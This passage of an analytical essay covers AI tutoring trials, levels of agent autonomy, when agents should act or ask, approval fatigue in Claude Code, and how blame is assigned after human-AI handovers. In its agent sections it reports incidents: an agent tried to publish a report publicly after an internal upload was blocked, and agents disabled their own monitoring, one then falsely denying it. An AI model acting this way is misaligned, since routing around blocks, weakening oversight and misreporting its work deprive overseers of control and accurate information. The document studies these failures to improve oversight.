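The last row matters most, because pupils answered that question without help. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors there was 5.5 percentage points, but the 95 per cent credible interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so there may be no advantage. The same pupil could have both kinds of session, so the trial could not measure the effect of months with one or the other.

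Tutors sent 74.4 per cent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. Pacing was the most common reason for changing a draft (44 per cent of changes). LearnLM had learned to withhold answers, but it kept asking probing questions after pupils had understood the point or lost patience, so the tutors had to judge when to stop.

The paper reports only five factual errors in the 3,617 drafts. But tutors found these by reviewing the messages they had edited or rewritten, so the count leaves out any error that reached a pupil because a tutor overlooked it and approved the draft.

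*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, without a human checking each message, to human tutoring and to no tutoring. Students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, took a test before and after a one-hour session. AI and human tutoring led to equivalent gains. An AI can therefore lead a single lesson about as well as a person can, at least with students who want to pass an exam. An hour is too short to answer the much harder question of whether an AI can get a reluctant 13-year-old through a school year.

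### Who answers for a pupil who learned nothing

Suppose a pupil copies her homework answers from a chatbot. The tutoring program estimates that she has mastered the skill and lets her choose her own problems. The teacher's dashboard shows that she is doing well, which on Lumilo means an error rate below 20 per cent over her last ten actions. Nobody gets an alert, and she fails the exam.

The teacher should have to explain how she checked the pupil's progress, but she deserves little blame for failing to act when the program sent no alert. She would deserve more if the dashboard had shown the pupil idle for weeks, or if she had moved the pupil ahead against the program's estimate, because she would then have had the information and made the decision herself.

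The school chose the program and decided how many pupils one teacher would supervise. It could also have caught the problem by giving pupils a short supervised test without AI every few weeks. If it never arranged one, it bears more of the responsibility than the teacher does.

In the Turkish experiment, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned similar pupils to the two chatbots, so the difference in their test results came from the design and not from how lazy the pupils were. This weakens any claim by the vendor that the pupil misused its product. A vendor that knows this and still sells schools a tutor that gives answers on request shares responsibility for the result. The vendor also sets the triggers that determine which pupils a teacher never hears about.

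The learner also has some responsibility, and more as she gets older. Part of school's purpose is to teach students when to ask for help. But it would be odd to blame a 13-year-old for failing to manage her own learning when she was using the program because she could not yet do so.

Tutors in the Eedi trial had to approve each message before LearnLM sent it, and they took ultimate responsibility for what it sent. That is fair as long as they have time to read each draft properly. But 82 per cent of them named supporting several pupils at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. If a company uses this to give each tutor more and more conversations, the tutors will remain responsible for messages they can barely check.

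The law may hold no one liable when a student fails to learn. In *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), a California appeals court rejected a claim by a high-school graduate who said he could read only at about the level of a ten-year-old. The judges found no workable standard for judging teaching and too many other possible causes of a pupil's failure. American courts have mostly followed this reasoning. A tutoring program's detailed logs might make the causes easier to trace, but courts would still lack a standard for judging the teaching.

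*Artificial Intelligence and Education* points out that research in the field goes back more than 35 years, while policy aimed directly at it is more recent. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, including when the results steer a pupil's learning, a description that fits knowledge tracing well. The Act also bans systems that infer pupils' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, so a European school can't use a camera that alerts the teacher when a child looks frustrated.

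For high-risk systems, the Act requires the school to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A teacher usually has the authority but may not have the time. In the classes Jin and colleagues studied, the average session lasted 38 minutes and had about 15 active pupils, which leaves about two and a half minutes per pupil.

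## AI agents that act, ask and hand back control

An AI agent here means software built on a language model that can take actions such as clicking through web pages, running code or sending emails. It can take far more steps than the person who gave it the job can check.

### From instruction to return

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train to Lyon and a hotel near the station for at most 300 euros. She has the lead while she gives the instruction. The agent drafts a plan. If it waits for her approval, she still leads, but if it shows her the plan and starts work, the lead passes to the agent. Before paying, it asks for her approval, which returns the lead to her for that one step. She can also override the agent by interrupting it, for example if she sees it choosing a night train. When the agent finishes, it hands the task back with an account of what it did.

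Who leads can therefore depend on the type of action. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) separates the authority to propose, execute, approve, stop and escalate, each of which can belong to a different party. The booking agent may search freely and propose a hotel but not pay for it.

Returning the task is also a handover, and the user needs situation awareness to take over. If she stops the agent after it has bought the train ticket, she has to find out that the ticket exists, whether she can cancel it, and whether a hotel is holding a room for her. Lou and colleagues also point out that agents may act on inferred preferences instead of stated ones. She may find that the agent has ruled out every hotel with breakfast because she skipped breakfast last time.

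### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what the user does:

| Level and role | Who plans the work | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | User | Does the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2: Collaborator | Both | Edits the plan or takes over the agent's work at any time |
| 3: Consultant | Agent, with the user's feedback | Pauses the agent or asks for changes, but may be unable to take over directly |
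| 4: Approver | Agent | Approves or rejects consequential actions and supplies things like passwords |
| 5: Observer | Agent | Watches a log and can shut everything down |

The paper applies all five user roles to one request, a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. An operator does the research while the agent suggests searches and summarises what she opens. A collaborator might give the agent the reading and do the data analysis herself. The agent asks a consultant what she wants from the report. It shows an approver a format it has already picked and asks her to confirm it. An observer just gets the report.

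Handovers change most between level 2 and level 3. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who can take over the work from the agent, but at level 3 she is a consultant who may only be able to send it a message and hope that it makes the change she meant. At level 5, she can override the agent only by ending the whole task.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can still be designed to consult its user before every action. But their proposed test for assigning levels seems to confuse autonomy with capability. It starts the agent with no help and adds user involvement until the agent reaches a set score. A weak agent built to act alone would fail the early rounds and get a low level, even though nothing in its design would make it stop and ask. This could matter because *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework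 (ARC)* (2026) has adopted the five roles and calls for stricter governance at higher levels.

A user can also have several roles in one job. Someone booking a trip is a collaborator if she edits the plan and an approver when the agent is ready to pay, so a single level for the whole product would hide these changes in role.

### When to act, ask or wait

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out when software should interrupt its user. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming emails and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It used that estimate to choose the option with the highest expected value: doing nothing, asking the user, or opening the calendar and filling in the appointment.

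Suppose an agent believes with probability p that the action it has in mind is right. A right action is worth 10 and a wrong one −30, so acting is worth

10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30.

If asking always leads to the right action but the interruption subtracts 2, asking is worth 8. The agent should then act without asking only when 40p − 30 is greater than 8, which means it must be more than 95 per cent sure. If the user is busy and the interruption subtracts 6, asking is worth only 4 and the threshold drops to 85 per cent. The threshold also rises with the harm a mistake would do. When asking is worth 8, the threshold is about 83 per cent for a mistake that can be undone at a loss of 2, and more than 99 per cent for a disaster with a loss of 300.

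In these examples, asking always beats doing nothing. Horvitz allows for the possibility that the user doesn't want the service at all, in which case even the question is a nuisance. Let p now be the probability that she wants it. Say that asking is worth 8 if she does and −2 if she doesn't, and that doing nothing is worth 0. Asking is then worth 10p − 2 on average, and there are two thresholds:

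| | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is free | Below 20% | 20% to 93% | Above 93% |
| Any question costs 4 more | Below 60% | 60% to 80% | Above 80% |
| Any question costs 6 more | Below 75% | Never | Above 75% |

An agent should act on less certainty when the user is busy. But Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is also more disruptive when she is concentrating on something else, which pushes the threshold for acting back up.

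LookOut also timed its offers of help, waiting longer when an email was long so that people could read it first. If nobody answered its question, it apologised and disappeared. An agent halfway through a booking can't always withdraw like this, because a half-finished booking may be worse than none.

The values in the rule should cover the whole task, not just the user's reaction to the question. Chen and colleagues note that people may dislike being asked for clarification in the moment, even though it improves the final result. A company that trains its agent on users' ratings of single replies could therefore teach it to ask too rarely.

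### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's Claude models. Much of the data came from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

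Anthropic reads this as a change in supervision, from checking every step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. People who trusted the agent from the start may be more likely to stay for 750 sessions. Experienced users may also attempt harder jobs, as the researchers acknowledge. And nobody knows how many turns called for an interruption, so the 9 per cent figure doesn't show how likely users are to step in when they need to.

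Claude itself stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The researchers had Claude sort the reasons for both kinds of stop:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
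| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a tenth of Claude's stops were requests for permission. In most of the others, Claude asked for information or decisions that the user was better placed to provide. Users also interrupted Claude to supply missing context, which suggests that it sometimes should have asked and didn't, but the data cannot show whether it generally stopped at the right moments.

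The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 per cent grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The user may have a lot to catch up on after a turn that long.

On Anthropic's public interface for developers, where agents do many kinds of work, people appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex, which are the hardest to supervise. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 per cent of actions seemed irreversible, which is reassuring, but nearly half of all actions were in software engineering, where people can test results and undo many mistakes. They would have fewer chances to correct the mistakes of an agent that deals with patients or money.

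### Systems built for joint work

Field data show how people use an agent, but not whether working with it produces better results than letting it work alone. Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford tested this with Collaborative Gym, in which a person and an agent share a workspace and either can act at any time. Real users preferred the joint result to a fully autonomous agent's in 86 per cent of comparisons for travel plans, 74 per cent for data analysis and 66 per cent for reviews of related research. These figures cover only tasks that the pair finished, so they leave out cases where working together kept them from finishing.

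Hussein Mozannar, whose work on learning to defer came up earlier, helped build Magentic-UI at Microsoft. Its users can edit the agent's plan, take over its web browser and approve risky actions. The system alone answered 30.3 per cent of a set of difficult research questions correctly. With a simulated user who had extra information about each question, it answered 51.9 per cent correctly, although it asked for help on only a tenth of the tasks. Occasional help can evidently improve accuracy a lot if it comes from someone who has the information the agent lacks. Real users often won't have it, and they may be away when the agent asks.

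AutoResearchClaw, a newer system for scientific research, schedules the switches between AI and human control. Zheng and colleagues describe AI agents that may move from one stage to the next by themselves, except at certain checkpoints, where a researcher decides whether the work continues. She can prepare for these checkpoints, which she can't do for an unexpected request. But Zheng and colleagues warn that a checkpoint is only ceremonial unless she can inspect the evidence, ask for more checks and actually stop the work. The agents also choose which hypotheses and results she sees, so they can influence the decision without having the authority to make it.

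### What developers tell their models

Developers have published rules for when their models should ask questions, what limits they should work within and what they should do when someone stops them. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, ask clarifying questions where appropriate, limit side effects and stay within bounds. For long tasks, the Model Spec requires an agreed scope that specifies when the agent must pause, and a time limit after which it must stop unless someone renews the scope. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while controlling their effects on the real world. The booking agent could presumably choose a window seat without asking, but would have to ask before buying a ticket that the user can't cancel.

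Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as by making choices that are easy to reverse. According to the constitution, a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. Claude may object to being stopped, but it must not resist through deception or sabotage.

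Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, is stricter about obstacles. It requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. It also requires them to accept shutdown, and it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans a revised version to guide development from 2027. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft also assesses whether a model could undermine control to the point that people can no longer reliably direct it, modify it or shut it down.

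All three companies want their models to let people stop them. It is harder to decide what an agent should do when something blocks its way but nobody has told it to stop. In the automatic mode of Claude Code described below, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. This avoids interrupting the user, but it works only if the agent understands why its first attempt was blocked. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public website instead. A separate safety check blocked the attempt. Under Microsoft's rule, the agent would have to determine whether it had hit a fault it may work around or a restriction it must obey.

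### Permission taken too broadly

An agent can also overstep without meeting any obstacle, by reading too much into an instruction. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers two such incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. In one, an agent doing a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team because it misread an earlier instruction, about different work, not to send messages. In the other, an agent moving a program to a new setting removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it hadn't.

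Both agents considered whether to keep the monitoring, but they took routine instructions as permission to weaken it. OpenAI suggests this could be a "benign" form of over-persistence, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

The act-or-ask rule helps explain why these cases called for asking. Even if an agent is 96 per cent sure that the user wants the monitoring gone, it should ask, because the threshold for acting without asking should be far higher when a mistake could do serious damage and may leave nobody able to notice the next one. Asking the user might not be enough, because someone who can order a repair doesn't necessarily have the authority to switch off the company's security alerts. A sensible default would be that permission to do a task never includes permission to change who can watch or stop the agent. Such a change would always need separate approval from whoever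 is in charge of the monitoring.

Because of the false denial, the user also took back the program believing that it was still monitored. An agent's own account of its work therefore isn't enough for a safe handover, and whoever takes over needs some way to check that account against the actual state of the system.

OpenAI had a related problem with a long-running model earlier in the year. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests, giving users more visibility and control, and monitoring the whole course of the agent's work. Monitoring the whole course matters because a series of steps can do harm even if each one looks harmless when the user approves it.

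### Approval fatigue and the cost of fewer checks

Asking before every action may not be the safest policy. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that some developers responded to Claude Code's constant requests by bypassing the checks altogether. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high rate alone doesn't show carelessness, but a test suggests that many people had stopped reading the requests.

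In this test, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, during which they were each asked to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

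The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100 per cent. Still, the gap is so large that more careful reviewers would probably not close it.

A poor reviewer also changes the act-or-ask rule, which assumed that asking always leads to the right action. Suppose instead that the user catches a share c of the wrong actions and corrects them. Each correction turns −30 into 10, a gain of 40, and each question costs 2, so asking beats acting only when

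40c(1 − p) > 2.

If she catches every mistake, the threshold is still 95 per cent. If she catches 13.6 per cent, asking beats acting only when the agent is less than 63 per cent sure, and doing nothing is then better than either. With these values, asking is never the best option if she catches fewer than one mistake in five.

But people pay more attention to some questions than others. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent showed them, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to carry out single actions. Plans come up less often, and users can compare them with what they wanted. An agent that asks rarely, and about decisions users care about, may therefore be supervised more closely than one that asks all the time.

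Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. In this mode, a classifier can block the agent's actions. If it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. This is a trigger in the sense used earlier, but it returns the lead to someone who may not have been following the work, just when the work has become confusing.

Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, but less clearly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The flagged sessions are also not a random sample.

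The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval doesn't keep people safe, but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through. In the test, manual review let through almost eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode, but the convenience of auto mode could offset some of that gain. If people respond by giving agents longer and riskier jobs, and the agents attempt eight times as many dangerous commands, about as many will get through as before.

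Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its earlier study, it argued against rules that would require approval for every action. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that argument, but the test supports it. A better rule would require that someone be able to notice a problem and stop the agent in time. A company could test this by staging a dangerous action, as Anthropic did.

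Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Like the boundary on a Mako robot, this protects people even when nobody is paying attention. The booking agent could have a payment card with a 300-euro limit, so the most it could waste with the card is the budget for the trip. The agent would still need to ask which hotel she wants.

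## Who is responsible when several parties led in turn

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone for a harm. The control condition requires that she contributed to the harm and could have acted differently. The knowledge condition requires that she understood, or should have understood, the situation well enough to see what would follow. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) applies both conditions to people who oversee machines. An overseer is responsible for a drone crash only if she helped cause it and understood why the drone was crashing and how to prevent it.

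When one person leads throughout a task, she usually has both the control and the knowledge that responsibility requires, or neither. Switching the lead can separate the two. Drivers taking over from software often take the wheel several seconds before they understand the traffic around them, so for that time they have control without knowledge. The software may have recorded exactly what is wrong, but it no longer steers the car.

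Ignorance isn't always an excuse. A driver who slept when she was supposed to stay available didn't know about the danger, but she can be blamed for falling asleep. Assigning blame after a switch therefore requires looking at people's actions well before the harm.

### One timeline, four rules

Suppose software is driving a car on a motorway when it detects a camera fault. Two seconds later, it signals the driver to take over. She takes the wheel three seconds after the signal, which is about the average response time, and one second later the car hits another vehicle.

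A rule that blames whoever led at the moment of harm, here the driver, is easy to apply, but it can reward a slow response. If she had taken five seconds to respond instead of three, the software would still have been driving at the moment of the crash, and she would have escaped blame. A driver who knew the rule would have a reason to keep her hands off the wheel whenever a crash looked likely.

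Another rule is to blame whoever had the last chance to prevent the harm. The answer then depends on how long it takes to avoid the other vehicle. If half a second of steering is enough, the driver could have started as late as 7.5 seconds. If it takes 1.5 seconds, someone had to start by 6.5 seconds, when the software was still driving. Software can't deserve blame, so the people who decided what it should do while waiting for the driver would be responsible. They could object that she might have taken over by 6.5 seconds if she had been half a second faster, but that would mean blaming her for taking an average amount of time.

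A third rule is to blame whoever created the danger. That could be the camera's supplier, a garage that fitted it badly, or an owner who ignored a warning to have it repaired. But cameras sometimes fail through no one's fault, and handovers exist partly to deal with such failures.

The last rule is to blame whoever designed the handover. The software waited two seconds between detecting the fault and signalling. Without this delay, the driver would have taken control at 5 seconds and had three seconds to act instead of one. The designers may have had a good reason for the delay, such as checking that the fault was real, because drivers learn to ignore a signal that gives false alarms. Even without the delay, the signal would have come at 2 seconds and given only six seconds' warning, near the bottom of the 5 to 15 seconds that researchers have recommended.

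The rules also respond differently to small changes in the timeline. The table assumes that avoiding the crash takes 1.5 seconds and that the software could still have braked or steered:

| | Led at the moment of harm | Could last have prevented it | Created the danger | Designed the handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original timeline | Driver | Software, so its designers | Whoever caused the fault | Designers, unless they can justify the delay |
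| Signal at 2 s, takeover at 5 s | Driver | Driver | Whoever caused the fault | Designers, if six seconds is too short |
| Signal at 4 s, driver too slow to take over | Software, so its designers | Software, so its designers | Whoever caused the fault | Designers, unless they can justify the delay |

The rules agree more often when only one party makes a mistake. If the driver grabs the wheel at 3 seconds for no reason and steers into another car, she led, she could have prevented the crash, and she created the danger.

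In the original timeline, the two conditions for blame work better than any single rule because they apply to every party at every moment. The driver had control for one second and almost no time to learn what was wrong, so she deserves little blame for that second. She might deserve more for an earlier choice, such as turning on the automation in fog. The designers had months to choose the timing and could have known that many drivers need more than three seconds, so they deserve more blame.

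### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that some harms fall into a "responsibility gap," where nobody is to blame. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them can predict and control what it does. But a machine that keeps learning may come to follow rules that nobody wrote or could have foreseen.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If a weapon chooses its own target and kills civilians, its programmers can say they warned the army about this risk. The officer who sent it didn't choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because someone must be responsible for deaths in war.

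Critics reply that people can foresee that a machine will be unpredictable, even if they can't foresee what it will do. A company that sells it anyway can be blamed for taking that risk. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* takes a similar view, treating AI's ethical failures as governance failures that result from human design choices. Some philosophers go further and argue that several people are usually responsible for these harms, so the practical problem is dealing with too many candidates.

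But taking a risk can be reasonable. Suppose a self-driving system crashes less often than people do, and its maker tested it carefully and warned drivers about its limits. If it then kills someone in a way that nobody could have foreseen, it is hard to say who did wrong. Critics can accept this and call the death an accident. They may still dispute whether a death caused by a machine's own choice calls for someone to blame, unlike a death caused by a falling branch.

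Khomkhunsorn, in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, takes a middle position by distinguishing several kinds of responsibility. He finds no gap in culpability, but finds gaps in accountability and in active responsibility. Accountability roughly matches answerability, and it can be missing when someone is to blame but nobody can explain what happened. Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm in advance. For example, a carmaker may never have assigned anyone to decide how long the software may wait before it signals. This kind of gap seems especially likely in handovers, because they fall between the work of those who build the automation and those who train its users.

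### The moral crumple zone

Switching the lead can also hide a gap in responsibility, because a person often has the lead at the end and is easy to name as the responsible party. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system over which she had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb blame and so protect the technology and its makers.

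Air France 447 was one of Madeleine Elish's main examples of a "moral crumple zone". Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' errors, although the automation had left them in a difficult position. But the co-pilot did stall the aircraft, so the crew still bears some of the blame. The term fits only when people receive more blame than their control and knowledge justify, as with a driver who had one second to take over, but not one who slept when she was supposed to be available.

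A company that tries to close a responsibility gap can create a crumple zone. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) covers a panel of 29 experts convened by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, 72 per cent of whom agreed that governance will fail if it treats AI agents as autonomous decision makers. The resulting article advised companies to name an accountable human for every decision, but also to share responsibility among everyone who built, deployed and scoped the system. SmarterArticles points out that naming one person is much easier than sharing responsibility. Naming a person helps with answerability, but it doesn't show that she could have prevented the harm.

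Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers for *From Tool to Agent*. The six doctors used AI as an assistant, made the final decisions and remained accountable for them. The five bank employees worked with software that approved or refused loans, and they had to explain its decisions to customers. One said, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." Two branch managers described refusals that took no account of why a customer had gone bankrupt, such as a natural disaster, and the software gave them few ways to add this information.

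The other five workers used systems that set schedules or made recommendations that everyone was expected to follow. They could depart from these, but then had to justify themselves. A recruiting director said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." A worker in this position takes a personal risk by overriding the machine and little risk by going along with it. That would probably make her less likely to override it, even if she knows she is allowed to.

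Lee and colleagues call the mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry". Their interviews provide clearer evidence about who has to explain a decision than about who gets punished for it, so they support only part of Elish's argument. The sample is small, and each arrangement came from a different kind of workplace, so the type of work could explain some of the differences between arrangements.

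### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, each may receive too little blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. *Human–AI Handovers* gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987. Earlier models had hardware that blocked dangerous settings, but the Therac-25 relied on software. When operators typed a certain sequence quickly, the software failed to detect that the machine was in the wrong mode, and the operators got no signal to step in. Engineers, programmers, hospital administrators and regulators all played a part, but none had clear responsibility for the handover between operator and machine.

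Sometimes no single contribution makes a difference. Suppose drivers need at least 7 seconds' warning to take over safely, and the original design gives them 10. Five teams each cut one second for their own reasons, such as reducing false alarms, which leaves drivers with 5. If any one team had kept its second, drivers would have had 6, which is still too short, so every team can truthfully say that the handover would have been unsafe without its cut.

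The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure responsibility in such cases in 2004. One counts the smallest number of other things, k, that would have to change before a party's action made the difference. The party's degree of responsibility is then

1/(1 + k).

If one other team had not cut its second, the warning would have been 6 seconds, and any remaining team could have raised it to 7 by not cutting its own. So k is 1, and each of the five teams has a degree of responsibility of one half. The halves add up to more than 1 because they measure how close each team came to being decisive, not its share of the damage.

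Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a party could expect given what it knew. A team that was sure nobody else was cutting would have expected a 9-second warning, which is safe, so its blame is zero. If it thought there was a 50 per cent chance that all the others were cutting too, its blame is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If all five teams were sure they were the only ones cutting, nobody is to blame by this definition, although together they made the handover unsafe. But the definition ignores whether they should have known. If the company had given a manager the job of tracking the total warning time, that manager would be the obvious person to blame.

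AI agents can make the chain longer and harder to follow. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how accountability is diluted across teams, suppliers and users. It adds that agents can start other agents, and that models learn from other models and from users' feedback. According to SmarterArticles, a framework in the journal *Digital Society* uses the term "responsibility cascade" for how moral responsibility weakens over the steps of an agent's work. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes recording the origins of what agents do so that people can measure, trace and act on responsibility. Such a record could show all five one-second cuts, but the company would still have to decide who should add them up.

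### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that people have meaningful control over a system if it meets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

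Having a human at the controls is not enough to meet either condition. If the car in the timeline detected the fault and kept driving at full speed, it failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to an obvious reason to slow down. The driver took the wheel without understanding the fault, so her takeover alone doesn't satisfy the tracing condition, though one of the designers might satisfy it. A car that slows down as soon as it detects a fault could meet both conditions even if nobody touches the wheel.

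The theory's main difficulty is deciding which reasons are relevant. The driver may want to keep her speed up because she is late, while others on the road want her car to slow down. The tracing condition also requires only one suitable person, so it doesn't determine how to divide blame among several. The condition is more useful before a harm than after one, because it gives designers a reason to ask who will understand the system at each stage of a handover.

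### Blaming whoever was in charge

*Human–AI Handovers* proposes basing accountability on the state in force when a decision was made, as recorded in the Reversal Register. If the AI was leading and the human monitor failed to override it despite a detectable signal, the monitor is responsible. If the system should have given a signal but didn't, its designers are responsible.

Investigators could use the record instead of relying on memory, and a company would find it harder to claim that the driver had been in charge all along.

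But the rule places responsibility for most of the timeline on the driver. From 4 to 7 seconds the AI was leading, but she had received a signal and had not yet acted on it, so she could be held responsible. From 7 seconds she was leading, so she was accountable. The designers are clearly responsible only for the two seconds of silence before the signal. The rule depends on whether a signal was detectable, but it doesn't specify how much time a person must be given to respond.

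*Human–AI Handovers* also suggests measuring reversal latency, the time from detecting a trigger to the effective change of state. In the timeline this is five seconds, made up of the software's two-second delay and the driver's three-second response. The log should record the two separately, because a company could otherwise present the whole five seconds as slow human reaction.

A better rule would transfer responsibility only after the new leader has had a reasonable time to understand the situation. If that time were 7 seconds, the driver would not be fully responsible until 11 seconds, and until then the designers would answer for harm caused by the lack of time. Evidence could override this presumption, for example if a recording showed that the driver saw the danger and deliberately ignored it. Companies might respond by signalling too early and too often, so someone would also have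 to monitor false alarms.

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) suggests assigning responsibility for software agents' work by stage. One person might be responsible for starting a task, another for approving the plan, and a third for putting the result into use. The terms of service it examined instead hold users responsible for an agent's output, however much the agent did by itself. Assigning responsibility by stage would preserve the record of earlier decisions, so the last person to act wouldn't automatically answer for all of them.

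### How onlookers assign blame

People who read about an accident don't apply any of the four rules consistently. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018 preprint; journal version 2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked Americans to judge stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a standby driver whose job was to correct mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. The 786 participants in the first study rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, on scales up to 100, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

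In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver steered into the pedestrian. Participants gave the driver who had made the mistake between 81 and 87 points and the other between 16 and 22, with little difference between humans and machines. In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to step in, so both had made a mistake:

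| Main driver and standby driver | Blame for main driver | Blame for standby driver |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Human and machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine and human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine and machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

When a human and a machine shared the driving, participants rated the machine 15 to 24 points less responsible than the human. A second study, with 779 people, had a similar result. A machine driving alone was rated 75.6, but one that shared the driving was rated 59.5 as the main driver and 48.5 on standby. Participants considered humans and machines about equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the difference. The difference disappeared in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

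These results only partly support Elish's idea. Working with a machine barely changed how much blame the human got. A main driver's blame was 77.7 with a machine and 73.5 without one, and a standby driver's was 72.7 and 74.0. The machine got less blame, but that blame didn't shift to the human. Manufacturers could benefit even if drivers are no worse off, and Awad and colleagues worry that juries would put too little pressure on carmakers.

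*An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) might seem to predict the opposite, that a driver who follows a machine's lead should get less blame. It proposes that people simplify a chain of harm by blaming whoever gave the order and treating the go-between as a tool. But people may not see the machine as a mastermind, and its designers may be too far from the scene to take that role. Also, neither of the two drivers in the car stories gave the other an order; each failed at their own job.

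None of these stories gave participants the most important fact in the timeline, which is that the human had only a second or two to act after the handover.

### How responsible the new leader feels

Other experiments measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens. Researchers can ask people about it directly or measure intentional binding, the tendency to experience the time between an action and its result as shorter when the action is voluntary.

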